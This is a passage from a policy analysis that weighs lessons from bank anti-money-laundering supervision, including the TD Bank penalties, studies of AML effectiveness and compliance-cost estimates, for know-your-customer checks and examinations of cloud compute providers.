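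TD agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, $1.3 billion to FinCEN, $450 million to the OCC and $123.5 million to the Federal Reserve. After the agencies credited some payments against others, the total was about $3.1 billion, more than the US bank's 2023 profit of $2.3 billion. The OCC (2024) also capped the assets of TD's two US banks and required a certification before they could pay dividends. The cap may hurt more than the fines, because the banks can't grow until they fix their anti-money-laundering program. The Federal Reserve faulted the US parent company for its oversight.

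The bank must pay for outside monitors for three years under the plea agreement and four under FinCEN's order. A consultant must also search transactions going back to 2018 for activity the bank should have reported, and finish by April 2027.

The penalties give other banks a strong reason to spend more on monitoring. But the penalties came more than a decade after TD's own employees had pointed out the gap, and private criticism during that time did not get the bank to close it. Examination seems to work only when examiners identify the specific failure and insist that the bank fix it by a set date.

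### The paperwork criticism and the 2026 proposals

Many bankers complain that examiners care too much about files and too little about crime. Treasury Secretary Bessent agreed in April 2026, when he accused Washington of measuring success "by the volume of paperwork", according to FinCEN. The examiners' manual gives the complaint some support, since several of its suggested tests compare one document with another, such as staff training records with the bank's training policy. Examiners can do these checks easily, but nobody can count the launderers a bank missed. Some respondents to FinCEN's 2020 request for comments said that unclear or inconsistent expectations among examiners made it hard to direct resources to the greatest risks (FinCEN, 2026).

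In April 2026 FinCEN, the OCC, the FDIC and the NCUA proposed new rules for AML programs. The Federal Reserve proposed its own version on July 7. FinCEN's proposal replaced one from 2024 that would have required a formal risk assessment and board approval of the program.

Under the 2026 proposals, an examiner would first check whether a bank had set up a program that suited its risks, and then whether the bank was carrying it out. If the program was well designed, the agencies would generally reserve enforcement for significant or systemic failures. For example, a bank that was a week late in reviewing 30 of its 10,000 alerts would have to improve but would probably not face a public order. A bank would still face one if its monitoring software never received half of its wire transfers.

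FinCEN also wants to keep examiners and auditors from replacing a bank's reasonable judgment about its risks with their own. Banking regulators would have to notify and consult FinCEN before taking significant AML action against a bank. FinCEN knows more than the regulators do about which reports help investigators, and it could make decisions more consistent across agencies. But consultation takes time, and FinCEN is much smaller than the banking agencies.

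A rule that gives banks credit for good design probably wouldn't protect a bank with the failures that prosecutors described at TD. TD's program looked adequate on paper, but a design that leaves out most transactions is not sound, and the failures were plainly systemic. The proposals are riskier at an earlier stage, when an examiner first finds a paused scenario or a late software project. Such a problem can look isolated for years, and an examiner who expects to have to defend every criticism to two agencies may let it go.

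The change may also be smaller than its supporters and opponents expect. The current manual already treats isolated and technical violations as minor. The reporting requirements would stay the same, so banks would still produce much of the paperwork that Bessent criticized.

The proposals were not yet final when Morrison Foerster reviewed them in late October 2026, and there is no sign that they have been finalized since. FinCEN's November proposal on due diligence takes the same approach. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill welcomed it for giving banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats.

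Regulators still punish banks for misleading them. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator fined Swedbank $50 million for withholding information from an investigation, not for any failure in its AML program. An examination system needs penalties of this kind because examiners depend heavily on what banks tell them.

### What the Bureau of Industry and Security can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security already has some of a bank examiner's powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can inspect the records of anyone subject to export rules, subpoena witnesses and check how buyers use exported goods. But its officers usually need the host government's cooperation to visit a data center abroad.

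The bureau does not have the staff to use these powers as a bank examiner would. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees for every kind of controlled export, and one officer covered most of Southeast Asia. No law requires it to visit cloud companies on a schedule. An investigator who relies on tips would probably not have heard about TD's unmonitored transactions, because the managers who knew about them kept quiet.

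A rough calculation suggests that regular examinations of compute providers would not need many people. The upper end of Commerce's 2024 estimate is 1,837 firms. If four examiners spent six weeks a year at each of the 25 largest, they would do 600 weeks of work, which is about 14 full-time jobs at 44 weeks a year. Sending one examiner to each of the other 1,812 firms for a week every 18 months would take about 27 more people. The government would also need managers, lawyers and travel money, but the total would still be small next to the thousands of people who examine banks.

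Finding qualified examiners would be harder. A compute examiner would have to understand corporate ownership, export law and how data centers work, and cloud companies can pay such a person much more than the government does.

### Certification, hired auditors and government evaluators

The government has considered cheaper ways to check on companies, such as the annual certification in Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal. If a certification turned out to be false, prosecutors could have used it against the company. But an honest company can certify a bad program if it doesn't know about the gaps. For several years, TD incorrectly reported in internal assessments that its software covered clearing-house payments, because nobody had tested it.

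Outside auditors are more likely to find such mistakes. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will also set up internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

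These commitments are voluntary and come more from AI companies than from firms that rent out computing power. Of the three largest cloud companies, Google has signed but Amazon and Microsoft have not. The standards could require auditors to look at how Google checks its cloud customers, but they might cover only the safety of its models.

An auditor also has a reason to please the company that pays the bill. FinCEN's arrangements for TD's monitor address this problem. The bank pays the monitor, but it had to propose at least three candidates for FinCEN to choose from. Nobody who had worked for the bank in the previous two years was eligible, and the bank may not hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for two years afterward. A compute rule could use the same method to choose auditors. It should also give the government access to the auditors' working papers, as bank examiners have to those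 of banks' auditors.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. These evaluators would resemble the examiners who work at the largest banks throughout the year. An evaluator on site every day can notice a change that a company would leave out of an annual certificate. But an evaluator who works with a company's staff for years may come to share their views or hope to work there.

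The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Its evaluators would go to AI developers, so they could help supervise companies that train models in their own data centers, where no cloud provider checks the customer. The evaluators would not by themselves reveal whether a small reseller had investigated the owner behind 2,000 chips.

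A full examination is the only one of these methods in which government employees regularly test a provider's customer checks and can order the provider to fix them. It would also be the most intrusive, because examiners would see the provider's confidential contracts and perhaps the plans of its customers' competitors. The methods work better together. Auditors could do most of the detailed testing, providers could certify basic facts such as the number of chips they rent out, and a small staff of examiners could check both the audits and the certifications.

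### Which tools would transfer

| Tool of bank supervision | Would it work for compute? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Planning examinations by risk | Yes | A list of providers, their chips and their largest customers |
| Using independent tests | Yes | Standards for auditors and access to their working papers |
| Analyzing reports before a visit | Partly | Regular reports from providers |
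| Sampling customer files | Yes | Access to contracts, bills and ownership records |
| Testing the monitoring of suspicious activity | Partly | Engineers, and limits on access to customers' data |
| Confidential findings | Yes | Legal protection for trade secrets |
| Orders to repair a program | Partly | Authority over the whole program, not only exports |
| Limits on growth | Possibly | A link between a provider's record and its chip licenses |
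| Reviews of past activity | Partly | Longer retention of records |

A compute provider has few large customers, so an examiner could read all of their files, which would be impossible for every customer at a large bank. Suppose a provider has 200 large customers and has failed to investigate the owners of five. A random sample of 20 files would have a 59 percent chance of missing all five. At four hours a file, a team of four could read all 200 in a little over a month.

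An examiner could also check whether the provider's customer records are complete. A reseller buys chip-hours from a larger cloud company and sells them on, so the totals bought and sold should roughly match. If it bought 20 million chip-hours last year and its customer records account for only 12 million, the other 8 million may have gone to an unrecorded customer or gone unused. The examiner could get the purchase total from the supplier's bills, which the reseller could not easily change. This check is similar to comparing all of a bank's payments with those its software screened.

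The examiner visiting the reseller that took the order for 2,000 chips would ask for the documents on the two holding companies and the name of the employee who approved the order. She might find a certificate of incorporation, a passport for the investor with a 32 percent stake, and nothing about the woman who controls all three companies. She would then ask how the reseller decided where the ultimate parent had its headquarters. If the salesperson had just accepted the customer's answer, the examiner could require a proper investigation while the customer was still using the chips.

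Testing whether a provider notices suspicious activity would be much harder. A bank examiner can read the transactions behind an alert, but a compute examiner would often know as little about the customer's work as the provider does. She could not easily judge whether the provider should have been suspicious, but she could still check that it had followed up on the warning signs it had chosen to watch.

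Unlike a bank, a cloud company has no depositors who might panic and withdraw their money, so confidentiality would mainly protect trade secrets and customers' privacy. A compute regulator could therefore publish more than bank regulators do, such as the share of large customers whose owners each provider had verified. Customers and the press could then put pressure on a provider that ignored the regulator's private criticism.

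The bureau can fine a company that breaks export rules, but it has no general power to order a cloud provider to fix its customer checks before a violation occurs. Congress would probably have to grant that power. The bureau has something like the asset cap, because a provider outside the United States may need a license from the bureau to get more chips. It could make new licenses depend on whether the provider had corrected earlier problems. This would put less pressure on providers that already had enough chips or could get them without a license.

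A review of past activity, like the one at TD, would show a compute regulator which customers a provider had served before its first examination. The 2024 cloud proposal would have let providers discard identity records two years after an account closed, so a review covering at least seven years, as TD's does, might find that many records had been discarded. The review also could not undo a finished training run, although investigators could use it to learn who had the resulting model.

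## Whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime

Examiners can check whether a bank files its reports, and law enforcement agencies can count how often their staff search them, but it is much harder to find out whether the rules reduce crime.

### Three meanings of "effective"

People who call an AML system effective may mean that firms comply with it, that the authorities use the information, or that crime falls. Suppose a bank reports the landscaping company with the unexplained cash deposits, and an IRS agent uses the report to convict the foreign equipment dealer who was laundering the money. The bank has complied and the agent has used the report well, but if the drug ring that supplied the cash hires another launderer a week later and sells as much cocaine as before, crime has not fallen. Crime could also fall without much work by investigators, if dealers kept their operations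 small because they were afraid of banks.

Most official evidence is about compliance and use. US examiners test whether banks follow the rules, and FinCEN publishes figures on how often investigators use the reports banks file. FATF's more ambitious evaluations cover whole countries. Officials from other countries grade a country's "technical compliance", meaning how well its laws match FATF's 40 recommendations. They also grade its "effectiveness" on 11 results, which FATF calls immediate outcomes, using a four-step scale from low to high.

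By 2022, most governments had passed the laws that FATF recommends, but FATF's own evaluators thought that few were getting good results from them. The share of countries that had satisfactorily implemented the recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022). But 97 percent of 120 countries got a low or moderate grade for preventing money laundering, according to NGM's *FATF AML report*.

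A high grade for effectiveness would not show that crime had fallen. Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) that FATF uses the label "outcome" for what are really activities or outputs, such as the work that agencies do. Being evaluated may also affect a country's grades. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found in *No Country for Dirty Money* (2025) that countries' average compliance scores rose by 0.34 to 0.44 of a grade during the roughly three years in which FATF was evaluating them, but by only 0.07 over the roughly seven years until the next evaluation.

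### How little criminal money governments recover

Critics of anti-money-laundering rules usually start with the share of criminal money that governments seize. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of the world's economic output. Governments were seizing and freezing less than 1 percent of illicit flows, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011). OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reported the study's more exact figure of about 0.2 percent. That rate implies seizures of about $3.2 billion if applied to the full $1.6 trillion, or about $1.8 billion if applied only to the proceeds of transnational organized crime, which the study put at 1.5 percent of world output.

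Pol's 2020 article, *Anti-money laundering*, has become the standard citation for the view that the system fails. He divided the about $3 billion recovered each year by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds and got 0.1 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes these figures. Pol also estimated that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered. But he warned in the abstract that the data were "poorly validated" and that his findings could not be definitive.

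In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) found no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, either worldwide or in any one country, and none for most of the harms that the rules are supposed to prevent. They therefore argue that success can't plausibly be measured by a reduction in those amounts. They also criticized FATF's evaluators for seldom trying to collect qualitative data or to analyze any of their data seriously.

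UNODC noted that its figure, the best-known estimate of money laundered worldwide, was consistent with the International Monetary Fund's range of 2 to 5 percent of world output. According to Fracassi and colleagues, that range goes back to a 1998 speech by the head of the fund. In 2009 it would have run from about $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion, so an estimate could easily fall within it and still be badly wrong.

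Even allowing for the poor data, governments seem to recover very little of what criminals make. If Pol's $3 trillion were three times too high, the recovery rate would still be only 0.3 percent, and the estimates that Fracassi and colleagues cite are all between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. But nobody can say whether the total amount of criminal money has gone up or down since the rules came in, because a fall of 20 percent would not show up in estimates that vary this much.

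Defenders of the rules reply that the amount seized doesn't measure deterrence. A system that deterred all laundering would recover nothing, because there would be nothing to seize. Rules that make laundering riskier should raise the price launderers charge. If the rules raised the average cost of laundering $3 trillion by one percentage point, criminals would lose $30 billion a year, ten times what governments recover in Pol's estimate, and some might give up. The recovery rate also doesn't count convictions, and bank records can help convict a drug dealer even after the money is gone.

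This reply is right about what the recovery rate measures, and Pol himself had called it only an "interim proxy" in *Uncomfortable truths* (2018). But the reply offers no evidence that the rules deter people. The $30 billion figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured how much the rules add to launderers' prices worldwide.

### What happened when Colombia tightened its rules

Economists have tried to work around the missing totals by studying sudden rule changes. They compare places where a change should have had a large effect with places where it should have had little effect, before and after the change. For example, if deposits grew by 10 percent a year in both drug-trafficking towns and other towns before a new rule, and afterwards by 8 percent in drug-trafficking towns and 10 percent elsewhere, the rule is a likely cause of the difference.

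Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026), in *Drug money and bank lending*, applied this method to Colombia, the world's largest producer of cocaine. In July 2008 the country's financial regulator ordered banks to build systems to keep out criminal money, with procedures for knowing their customers and reporting suspicious transactions. The banks took about 18 months to build them. In early 2010 the number of laundering cases that prosecutors received more than doubled within a quarter, which the researchers treat as the start of real enforcement.

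Slutzky and colleagues measured each municipality's involvement in the drug trade by how much cocaine the authorities confiscated there between 1999 and 2007. After enforcement began, deposits grew more slowly where confiscations had been high. Annual growth was 1.2 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in confiscations, compared with an average of 9.5 percent before the rules. Corrupt local police might confiscate little cocaine in places with a lot of it, so the researchers repeated the test using only seizures by the national armed forces and found similar results.

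To check whether drug traffickers had simply deposited their money in other towns, the researchers looked at what Colombian residents held in Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Luxembourg and Switzerland, which they classed as having a high risk of laundering. If the same amount of drug money had still been entering Colombian banks, about as much should have continued to flow abroad. Instead, these holdings fell by about 37 percent relative to those in lower-risk countries.

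The Colombian study is good evidence that strict rules, once enforced, can keep some criminal money out of banks, but it doesn't show that the traffickers earned less. The study suggests that launderers may have moved into illegal gold mining, since Colombian auditors found that 63 percent of the mining sector was operating illegally in 2011, up from 36 percent a decade earlier. Some of that rise must have come before enforcement began in 2010, so it is weak evidence of such a shift. A more telling figure is Colombia's estimated cocaine output, which rose by 31 percent in 2017 alone, seven years after enforcement began. Output depends on many other things, but keeping drug money out of the banks was not enough to shrink the trade.

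### Tougher enforcement in the United States

US enforcement became much harsher at the end of 2012, when HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion and a small bank in Delaware lost its charter. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compares counties that the White House had designated as centers of drug trafficking, about 17 percent of the total, with other counties from 2010 to 2016.

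They found no noticeable change in crime. Of eight measures based on FBI data, including murder, robbery and car theft, only burglary fell, by about 4.5 percent. That result barely passed a lenient statistical test that one in ten purely random results would also pass. With eight measures, one such result could easily be chance.

The finding does not rule out a modest benefit. The estimated change in violent crime was a rise of 0.4 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points in either direction. The crime measures also leave out drug dealing and money laundering, the crimes that bank rules should affect most. And because enforcement was national, a comparison between counties would not have detected a reduction that was equal in every county.

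The researchers found that the total number of branches hardly changed, but in the drug-trafficking counties small banks closed branches and lost deposits while large banks gained both, probably because compliance costs small banks more in proportion to their size. The researchers also checked whether dirty money had moved from banks into restaurants, bars and other businesses that handle a lot of cash. In the drug-trafficking counties, the number of these businesses grew about 3 percent less than the number of other businesses, which suggests that the money had not moved into them.

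As large banks took over, the number of suspicious activity reports from these counties rose disproportionately. Ağca and colleagues give three possible reasons. Large banks may have been better at finding launderers, filed more defensive reports, or accepted more criminals as customers because they thought the government would never dare to prosecute them. The data fit all three, so a regulator could not tell from the number of reports whether the system was getting better or worse.

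### Catching more launderers without reducing other crimes

Fracassi and colleagues conducted the broadest test so far. FATF sets the order of its evaluations years in advance, at the start of each round, so the timing of a country's evaluation does not depend on how much crime it has at the time. The researchers matched each country under evaluation with five countries of similar wealth, population and past compliance that were not being evaluated in the same years.

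Detected money laundering cases rose by 31 percent in the evaluated countries. The researchers found no effect on corruption, fraud or human trafficking over the next four years. They also looked at overdoses, drug treatment and the retail prices of heroin and cocaine. If laundering had become much more expensive, dealers might have passed some of the cost on to their customers, but drug prices did not change measurably.

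Fracassi and colleagues do not conclude that the rules fail. Crime statistics are full of errors, and four years may be too short for new laws to change how criminals behave. Better detection also raises the number of known crimes while deterrence lowers the number committed, so the two effects can cancel out in the figures. The 31 percent is also ambiguous, because prosecutors may bring more cases when foreign evaluators are about to count them.

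Together, these studies suggest that enforcement changes where criminals keep their money and how many launderers the authorities catch. None of them found a clear fall in the underlying crimes, though all would have missed a small one.

### Where the money goes instead

One explanation for these results is displacement, in which criminals move from strict banks or countries to laxer ones. Fracassi and colleagues call this the "weakest link" problem. A country can therefore reduce laundering at home while the total amount stays the same.

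*Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) found that US banks under pressure to raise profits adopt laxer reporting policies and attract criminal customers. According to Aldama-Navarrete's *Dark Banking*, drug cartels' activity in Mexico increased local bank deposits until voters elected a "law-and-order" government, and money then flowed into branches of US banks along the border. The money moved because of a general crackdown on crime rather than a new bank rule, but the case shows how quickly criminal money can cross a border.

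The US enforcement study points to a different kind of movement, with business going from small banks to large ones. This shift is not necessarily reassuring, because large banks are not always more careful. TD Bank was a large bank, and its monitoring failures happened partly in the same years.

Displacement would be a similar problem for compute rules. If a US provider refuses an order for 2,000 chips and the customer rents the same number from a company in a country without such rules, the refusal will appear as a success in the provider's records even though the customer still got the chips.

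### Preventing something that rarely happens

Money laundering is common, so banks and governments can learn from experience. US firms file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, and the effect of a rule change can be visible in the number of prosecutions within a few years. Nobody has comparable experience with catastrophes caused using rented computing power. The absence of a catastrophe would not show that a compute rule worked, because there might have been none without the rule.

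Several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that customer checks work. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year without checks and 1 percent with checks that work. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then 82 percent if the checks are useless (0.98¹⁰) and 90 percent if they work (0.99¹⁰). Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after ten such years, be about 53 percent confident that the checks work. Reaching odds of ten to one that they work would take about 227 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout, which AI is changing far too fast to allow.

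Supporters of compute rules can answer that a scheme can be worth having without a measurable record. If a scheme cost $200 million a year and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, it would pay for itself by preventing one catastrophe every 5,000 years. People buy fire insurance without waiting for statistics on their own house. The low recovery rate that counts against bank rules would be irrelevant here, since a single success could outweigh thousands of pointless checks.

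This argument works equally well for a scheme that does nothing. No one could detect a change of one catastrophe in 5,000 years, so the scheme's supporters could keep claiming that it had paid for itself. They could also justify almost any expense by assuming a larger disaster. A fire insurer at least has records of many other houses, but a compute provider's records of refused customers don't show what those customers would have done. Some may have been honest companies with confusing paperwork.

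The possible damage is a good reason to try customer checks before anyone can prove that they work, but not to keep checks that fail tests they could have passed. Preventing a catastrophe requires earlier steps, such as identifying customers and spotting false companies, and people can measure whether providers succeed at these. If front companies regularly get past the checks, the scheme is probably not preventing much.

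Some of the aims also concern events that are easier to observe than a catastrophe. Investigators can discover violations of the November 2026 chip rule and cases of hackers renting servers under false names. Both probably happen often enough for the government to learn from them.

### Measurements to plan from the start

Banking regulators looked for evidence only after they had built their system, when nobody could reconstruct how much laundering there had been before it. A compute regulator could avoid this problem by collecting baseline data early. The November rule requires data centers already serving restricted companies to apply for licenses. These applications will give the government a rough count of such services, although it will leave out those whose operators don't come forward.

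The total is also easier to establish for compute than for criminal money, because chip makers know how many advanced chips they have sold. If they had sold five million and providers could name a verified final user for four million, the regulator would know that a fifth of the chips were unaccounted for. This would measure how much the scheme covers, not how much harm it prevents, but bank regulators have never had even a measure of coverage for criminal money.

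Several other measurements would need preparation before the rules took effect:

- The regulator could hire people to pose as customers with concealed owners, as researchers did with firms that sell shell companies. If 30 out of 100 got through, the true failure rate would probably be between 21 and 39 percent. Since the regulator would know the right answer in each case, this is the most direct test of whether checks work.
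- Investigators could look closely at a random sample of large customers that no provider had flagged. If they examined 200 and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly sure that fewer than 1.5 percent of such customers were a problem. That might still be too many if one bad customer could do enormous harm.
- Providers could report refused orders, and the regulator could check whether the same people obtained chips elsewhere within a year. This would show how much of the apparent success was displacement.
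- The agency that received suspicious activity reports could record what it did with each one, including those it dismissed. It could then tell providers which kinds of report had been useful and notice if more reports were producing fewer good leads.

A compute regulator could also test whether examinations work by varying their timing. Fracassi and colleagues could study FATF's evaluations because FATF evaluated countries on a fixed schedule. The regulator could randomly assign providers to be examined in the first or second year, then send the same test customers to both groups. If the examined providers caught 80 percent of the test customers and those not yet examined caught 50 percent, the examinations would be the likely reason.

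Delaying the rules for half the providers would be a bad idea, because dangerous customers could go to the exempt half. Delaying only the examinations would do much less harm, since a small staff could not visit every provider in the first year anyway. The regulator should keep the order of examinations secret, or customers with something to hide might choose a provider that was not due for inspection soon.

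## What the rules cost and who pays

Under AML rules, banks pay for compliance staff, software and auditors. They also lose business when they refuse customers or when customers give up partway through the checks. Customers spend time answering questions and lose some privacy. The government pays for examiners and for FinCEN's database. Most published figures cover only what banks spend directly on compliance, and even those vary widely.

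### Surveys by a software vendor

The best-known estimates of what financial crime compliance costs come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells data and software for checking customers. It put the cost to US financial firms at $40.7 billion for 2021 and $45.9 billion for 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Its 2022 total for the United States and Canada was $56.7 billion (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2022), and the next edition raised that to $61 billion (LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Study Reveals Annual Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Totals $61 Billion* (2024)). LexisNexis commissioned the consultancy Forrester to do the research for that edition (Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023)).

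The company has explained its method most clearly for its British edition. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) asked 300 people at financial firms what their firms spent each year on all financial-crime compliance, then multiplied the average by the number of firms in the country. This method overestimates the total if large firms are overrepresented in the survey. Suppose a country has 1,000 firms, of which 10 spend £20 million each and 990 spend £100,000 each. The true total is £299 million. If one large firm and nine small ones answer the survey, their average is £2.09 million and the estimate is £2.09 billion, about seven times the true total. LexisNexis has adjusted its method for firm size, which should reduce this error but may not remove it.

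*True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance* (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2024) reports a median compliance cost of £6.9 million a year for British firms managing less than £49 million in assets, which is hard to believe. That is at least 14 percent of the assets, and a fund manager charging clients 1 percent a year would earn less than £500,000 on that amount. A payments company can have a large business without managing much money, but it seems unlikely that most of these firms were like that.

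### What GAO measured at eleven banks

In 2020 GAO estimated what eleven banks and credit unions had spent in 2018 to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act by adding up staff time, software and payments to outside firms. The totals ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. GAO left out sanctions checks, overhead such as office space, and fines. Fines for the whole industry came to $5.2 billion between 2009 and 2015. GAO did count the time of tellers and branch managers, and its estimate for one large bank was $15 million, more than the $13 million budget of the bank's AML department.

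Customer due diligence accounted for 29 percent of the banks' costs on average, and reporting for 28 percent. The checks on a new account cost $15 on average, ranging from $5 to $44. Bank staff needed about half an hour to collect and review information on a personal customer and more than an hour for a business. A cash report cost about $7.

Suspicious activity reports cost between about $300 and $18,000 each. The most expensive came from a small bank that filed two all year and spent about 80 hours on each. Both concerned possible fraud involving older customers. The cheapest came from a bank that mostly reported structuring and spent less than two hours per report.

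Filling in and filing the reports made up about 7 percent of what banks spent on suspicious activity reporting, while monitoring and investigation made up 83 percent. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. A shorter form would therefore save banks very little, and software that raised fewer pointless alerts would save them much more.

GAO's figures can be used to make a rough estimate of the national total, which GAO did not estimate itself. The average suspicious activity report cost the eleven banks about $800. US banks and credit unions filed 2.2 million reports in 2025, which would cost about $1.8 billion at that rate. Reporting made up about a quarter of the eleven banks' compliance costs, so the total for all banks would be around $7 billion. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because GAO warned that its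 banks were not representative, two of them filed nearly all the reports, and wages have risen since 2018. LexisNexis's figure of $45.9 billion, however, is more than six times as high.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. LexisNexis's covers the whole financial sector and all work against financial crime, which presumably includes sanctions checks and precautions that no law requires. It also relies on estimates by compliance professionals, whereas GAO built up its figures task by task. LexisNexis benefits if firms think compliance is expensive, and its 2023 announcement of rising British costs promoted one kind of software as "increasingly like a next-generation solution". GAO's figures are the better guide to the cost of a particular duty, such as checking a new account.

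### New official surveys

US regulators have been preparing their own cost surveys since 2025. The FDIC's *Survey of the Costs of AML/CFT Compliance* would go to 1,928 banks and take each about eight hours to complete. According to regreport.info's *FDIC seeking comments on proposed AML/CFT burden survey* (2025), banks would report what share of their costs goes to suspicious activity reports and to sanctions, and separately what they spend on work the law does not require. The answers would help explain the gap between the GAO and LexisNexis cost estimates.

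FinCEN planned a similar survey of other financial businesses and expected answers from hundreds of thousands of them, according to American Banker's *Fincen seeks comment on costs of nonbank AML compliance*. In April 2026, the Treasury Department said it was sending the survey to the White House budget office for approval (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026)). The survey is to begin as a pilot limited to money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters (PolicyRisk's *Treasury Surveys Banks on Hidden Costs of Fighting Money Laundering* (2026)). The agencies do not appear to have published results yet.

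These surveys will also be biased. Answering is voluntary, and the FDIC has told banks that it intends to use the answers to reduce regulation, so banks that find the rules expensive have the most reason to reply and little reason to estimate their costs conservatively.

FinCEN's November 2026 proposal would end repeated checks on the owners of existing business customers. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026) reports that FinCEN assumed 14,554 institutions each open 1.5 business accounts per working day, or about 5.46 million a year. FinCEN did not estimate the savings in dollars, partly because it lacks good data on how many of these accounts belong to existing customers. If a million of the accounts belonged to existing customers and each check took the customer 20 minutes, the change would also save customers about 330,000 hours a year.

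### Why small banks pay proportionally more

Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks in GAO's study and 0.6 percent at the three largest. The usual explanation is fixed costs, which a bank has to pay however few customers it has. Nine of the eleven banks hired an outside auditor to test their programs, at an average of about $14,000. That would be 1.4 percent of expenses for a bank with $1 million in operating expenses. One of the two largest banks spent about $600,000 on testing by its own staff, which would be 0.06 percent for a bank with $1 billion in operating expenses.

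Other costs grow with the number of customers, so they don't put small banks at a disadvantage. When the rule on beneficial owners took effect in 2018, one very large bank spent $3.7 million preparing for it and opened more than 36,000 accounts for companies that year, or roughly $100 per account. A small credit union spent less than $100 and opened one such account.

A cost of 2 percent would not usually put a bank out of business, and it doesn't easily explain why small banks in drug-trafficking counties closed branches after enforcement became harsher at the end of 2012. GAO chose banks that had not recently been under formal AML enforcement, so its figures leave out what a bank spends on lawyers, consultants and reviews of old transactions after examiners find a serious problem. Small banks may have closed risky branches to avoid that expense.

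GAO found that the banks generally did not charge customers directly for compliance, but they limited access to some higher-risk products and services to keep costs down. Some of the burden therefore falls on the customers a bank decides not to serve.

### Commerce's estimate for the cloud proposal

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal for cloud companies would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the number of resellers was uncertain.

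Commerce assumed that checking a customer would take an employee 20 minutes. At the wage it used, about $118 an hour including benefits and overhead, that comes to about $39 per account. Its totals imply the other assumptions:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms running a program | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts checked per firm each year | 100 | 1,000 |
| New accounts checked across the industry | 2,000 | 1.8 million |
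| Annual cost of the checks | $77,880 | $71.5 million |

The low estimate is far too low because it assumes only 2,000 new foreign accounts a year across an industry that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The high estimate includes many telecommunications resellers that probably do not sell cloud services, but it also assumes that the largest providers open only 1,000 foreign accounts each. If one of them opened a million, its checks alone would cost about $39 million at Commerce's rate, though software could do many of them for much less. The range may contain the true cost, but only because some of the errors offset each other.

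Industry commenters told Commerce in 2021 that providers collected little customer information. This undermines the low estimate's assumption that half of the firms would not need to spend time studying the rule because many already collected similar information. Commerce also left out foreign resellers' compliance costs and did not estimate how much business US providers might lose to foreign competitors.

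Under the high estimate, fixed costs could be a heavy burden for a small reseller. Each firm would spend about $48,000 a year updating its program and certifying it to Commerce, regardless of how many customers it has. That works out to about $4,800 per new foreign customer for a reseller that adds 10 a year, and about $5 for one that adds 10,000. The check itself would add $39 per customer in either case. Small firms could save some of this by adopting a supplier's program.

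Commerce budgeted $409,200 for its own review of 500 notifications, with two officials spending ten hours on each at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to just over $1 million. Neither sum would pay for regular examinations, since the team of about 40 examiners sketched earlier would cost nearly $9 million a year at the same hourly rate.

### Checking every account or only the largest customers

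Egan and Heim argue that compute KYC would be cheap because it would affect very few customers. One objection is that a provider would have to screen every customer to find those few.

Suppose a provider opens a million accounts a year and has 200 customers above a high threshold of computing power. It could check every new account, which cost the banks GAO reviewed $15 on average. Or it could spend $25,000 investigating the owners of each large customer, as in the earlier example. The second option would also require software to add up each customer's use and staff to investigate accounts that seem to belong together. Reviewing 1,000 groups of accounts, at four hours each and $100 an hour, would cost $400,000.

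| | Every new account | Only customers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Cost per check | $15 | $25,000 |
| Total for checks | $15 million | $5 million |
| Software to add up use | None | $500,000 |
| Review of linked accounts | None | $400,000 |
| Total | $15 million | $5.9 million |

Thorough checks on only the large customers cost less than half as much as simple checks on everyone, even though each thorough check costs more than 1,600 times as much. If each of these large customers spends at least $10 million a year, the $5.9 million is no more than 0.3 percent of what they pay. The saving would disappear if the provider lowered the threshold to cover about 560 customers. The two options also serve different purposes. Simple checks on every account leave records that could help trace a hacker who rented one small server, while checks on only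 the large customers would not.

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have had to ask every customer to find the foreign ones, so the reply to Egan and Heim is right in that case. But a provider can find the accounts above a computing-power threshold without identifying anyone, because it already measures each customer's use for billing.

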